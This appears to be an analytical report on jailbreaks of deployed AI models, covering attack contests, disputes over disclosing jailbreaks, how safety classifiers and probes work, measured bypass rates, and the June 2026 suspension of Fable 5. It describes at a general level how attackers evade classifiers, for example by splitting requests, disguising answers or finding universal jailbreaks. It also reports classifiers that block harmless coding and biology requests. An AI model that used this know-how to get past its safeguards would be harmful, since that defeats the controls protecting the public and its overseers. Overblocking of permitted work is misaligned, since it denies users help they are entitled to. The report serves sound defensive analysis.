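Attack competitions cannot show how often real attacks succeed. In the prompt injection contest, competitors saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal who plants text on a web page would normally know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to the agent's answers, or who had months to work and a larger reward, might do better.

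The rates are also easy to misapply. The 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks, and most emails and web pages contain no attack. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low rate is a meaningful risk because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But a contest in a simulated office does not measure how many attacks real users encounter or how much harm each successful one does, so the rate alone is not enough to estimate the number of successful attacks or the total harm.

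### A firm that finds flaws and sells protection

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in its results, since customers who worry about attacks are more likely to buy protection. Dziemian (2026) summarised the contest for the company's blog in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The post includes an invitation to book a demonstration of Gray Swan's testing and monitoring products, and it omits the paper's caution that the rates are an upper bound. Gray Swan also faces pressure to understate the risk, because the companies whose models it ranks sponsor its contests and buy its services. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the paper that ranked their models.

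Kolter's position makes this more delicate because he has some responsibility for the safety of OpenAI's models while his own firm, Gray Swan, compares them with competitors' models. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, soon after Gray Swan's launch, and became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions about new models. He is also a senior author of the 2026 paper.

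Gray Swan publishes an independence policy alongside its test results. The rankings do not consistently favor OpenAI. Anthropic's models did best in both of the contests described above, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break in a November 2026 contest, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence either way. The design of the contests provides better safeguards. Competitors do not know whose model they are attacking, government experts heard the appeals in 2025, and the test software from the later contest is public, so other researchers can run attacks on the same scenarios. I would trust the order of the models more than any claim about how worried a customer should be.

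### The dispute over reporting

A contest gives people permission to attack and a place to send the results, and someone who finds a jailbreak outside one often has neither. In ordinary software security, the usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

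Jailbreaks fit poorly into these arrangements. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that many companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that those that do usually require a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids the researcher to discuss the findings. They also object that companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though they have an interest in finding that a jailbreak was not serious. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers.

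Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the missing reporting channels is partly first-hand. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says such programmes do not suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on feedback buttons and forms within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google may well be right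 that a lasting fix is hard to find, since adaptive attacks have often defeated published defences, but that is hardly a reason to refuse reports.

The companies' case for secrecy is that early publication would give attackers a working method before there is a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that this is a serious risk, and they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Their objection is to agreements with no time limit and no exceptions, which may stop a researcher from warning a government or another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's two programmes show how much the terms can differ:

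| | Weapons-related jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Bounty | None |

The first programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend Fable 5. A better reason may be that defenders can repair software once they know how someone might attack it, but there is no comparable repair for a leaked weapon recipe. Jailbreaks are also harder to declare fixed than ordinary software flaws,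 since a model can learn to refuse one wording and still accept another. These points justify keeping the details secret for longer, but not a permanent ban on saying that a safeguard failed and how long the company took to respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, because a company that records a report of a dangerous flaw may create evidence of its own negligence. But they also cite Anthropic's warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone malicious who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

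Researchers who refuse a non-disclosure agreement can stay silent or publish. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, usually publishes, but in July 2026 he said he was withholding a technique. It is odd for public safety to depend on one person's judgement about which methods are too dangerous to share.

Researchers may also hesitate because testing can break a company's terms of use. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, asked companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for doing safety research in good faith. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers as unsure whether such protections apply to jailbreaks.

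In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, alert every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a group from six American universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI. This open-source tool forwards reports of AI flaws to the center, which handles them under its existing process. Researchers can now submit a report without first signing a company's contract, but the project is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to engage with it.

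## Safeguards on deployed models and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Besides training the models they host to refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic and OpenAI run safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In June 2026, Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, went off the market for almost three weeks because of a dispute over one such system.

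### How a safety classifier works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to allow and block. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes large numbers of requests and answers for each category. Other software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these labelled examples and from a stock of harmless text. To change what is blocked, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

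The 2025 system had one classifier that read the request and another that read the answer as the model wrote it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off when the estimate passed a threshold. An attacker therefore needed a single input that got past both classifiers and the model's own refusals.

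Suppose a classifier gives each exchange a score s, and the system blocks it when s is at least τ. The two error rates are

missed attacks = P(s < τ, given a harmful exchange)
false positives = P(s ≥ τ, given a harmless exchange).

Lowering the threshold τ reduces missed attacks but increases false positives, and only a better classifier can reduce both. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate affects many people. At a rate of 0.38%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would block 3,800 of them.

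A company can also set τ so low that it knowingly blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that lowers the score only a little should then unlock a request inside the margin, where little harm is likely.

### From the 2025 tests to the successor system

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the work, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique, and nobody did. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation and refused an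 extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, an increase that was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a demonstration protected by classifiers. The classifiers held for five days. By the end of the week, four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not know, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

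*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had found ways to disguise answers so that they looked harmless when read without the request. The group therefore built a classifier that reads the request and answer together. This took more compute, so they first ran a check that used less and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

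In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal state:

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is that internal state, w and b are parameters learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

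The group paid people to attack four versions. It counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
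| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from a single jailbreak. If the final version were no better than the third, the expected number of serious jailbreaks in 198,000 independent attempts would be 1.7, and there would be one or none nearly half the time. If it were no better than the first version, there would still be one or none about 12% of the time.

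In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a technique that got the final version to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A month after the paper appeared, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

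### Measurements on deployed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that the time they needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. It also gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the protection is concentrated where companies have worked hardest. Scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credits the gains to engineering investment.

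DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did far worse. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI in May 2026 on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, but three attacks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain, and none took the attacker more than two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could strengthen the safeguards on the service it hosts, but not on copies people have already downloaded.

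In July, FAR.AI compared four models from different companies in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It used an automated toolkit that combined known techniques to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It warns that a skilled attacker who learned from each failure would probably do better.

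AISI did better against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had given the testers the exact wording of its policy, its safety monitor's reasoning and immediate notice of what the classifiers flagged. FAR.AI's figure is for someone recombining known attacks, while AISI's is for experts with inside information. Most real attackers probably fall somewhere between. OpenAI worked to block these jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. AISI had also broken the previous model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

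These tests all concern weapons or cyberattacks, the main dangers that the classifiers guard against. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an automated study, mostly covers other subjects, including hate speech, misinformation, fraud and bad medical advice. Franco tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests and tried two attack methods on each one. The attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8. The success rate was highest against the newer Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, but Franco used a different attacking model for that test.

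Fable 5 did better partly because it replied to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the more effective method succeeded at almost the same rate on both, 9.7% and 10.1%. The difference was much larger on the cybersecurity requests, which are closest to what Fable 5's classifiers cover. On those, 0.28% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8. But Franco did not model the filters and monitoring of a full commercial service, so even these figures do not measure the classifiers directly.

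### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Amazon researchers then reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the controls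 the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

According to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government's reason was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. This argument is serious because, if only safeguards separate the public model from Mythos 5, a sufficiently broad bypass gives the public access to Mythos 5. Officials called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, they acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

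Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, it added that every model it had tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code.

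If those tests are right, the reported outputs gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests do not show what the same method might have produced from a harder target, although Anthropic says that it exposed no capability unique to Mythos. The company's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is a little generous, because its later post on cyber safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers therefore failed to block something they were meant to block.

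In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the model the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and noted how quickly the restriction had failed. CNAS was more concerned with the lack of any agreed procedure. It considers jailbreaks inevitable and argues that the government needed a standing process to reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk.

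The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, which the company had trained the classifier to stop, so it has the same weakness as any static test.

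The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so users still got an answer. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models but also inconvenience legitimate users.

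Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology remained blocked. The drop shows how much of the original disruption to users came from deliberately broad rules, but it doesn't measure false positives in coding.

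### Can anyone build a guardrail that cannot be bypassed?

Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by leading companies. AISI's record supports this, since its testers have found much broader jailbreaks in every system they examined. Two theoretical papers go further and argue that some kinds of perfect filter are impossible.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov and colleagues draw on the classic result in computer science that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. A language model can write programs, as well as text that means something only after the reader has decoded it, so a filter that had to judge the meaning of every possible output correctly would face the same obstacle. They also raise the familiar problem of an attacker who splits a forbidden request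 into harmless ones.

The first of these arguments implies that any filter will either miss some attacks or block some harmless requests. A filter could still miss fewer attacks by blocking anything it cannot interpret, but it would annoy more users. A safety margin makes the same tradeoff to a lesser degree. Splitting a request is harder to stop. Companies can look for suspicious patterns across an account's history, as OpenAI does, but an attacker can use several accounts or several companies' models.

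In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Roughly, the filter lacks the time the model has to work out what the prompt means. They prove a related result for filters on the model's answers.

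These proofs concern the worst case. They show that such models and prompts exist, but not that every deployed model is one of them or that attackers can find prompts that work in practice with little effort. They also assume that the filter is outside the model. Anthropic's probe avoids that assumption because it reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the prompt, although nobody has proved that a probe is secure.

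An imperfect safeguard can therefore still make attacks harder. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak and each jailbreak had a 90% chance of working, the chance of getting through 50 in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because one that works on the first exchange will probably work on the rest. This is why both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks and worry less about narrow ones.

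Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But companies cannot rely on this. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on a cybersecurity test, and 83.0% when attacked with the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found. With the safeguards on, that jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of tasks, which OpenAI then reduced to zero.

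### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, companies and governments need a way to decide which ones are emergencies. Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the Fable 5 dispute, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have, including weaker models |
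| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain it more easily |

The sum gives a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores are. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for example if no fix is available, but may not lower it.

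Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw at that time, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

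The scale gives low scores to findings that weaker models can match, which turns Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 into a general rule. This is sensible for judging a single output, but a report contains only what its finder tried, and a technique that has so far produced trivial results may be capable of more. The rule also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards. If anyone can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $24, attackers arguably already have its cyber abilities, so a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in another model looks less severe.

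CNAS had suggested four somewhat different axes a few days earlier. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's scale does not score this separately. CNAS also suggested that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and assess its severity. Anthropic intends to use its scale to calibrate its own response, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection to companies grading their own jailbreaks applies too.
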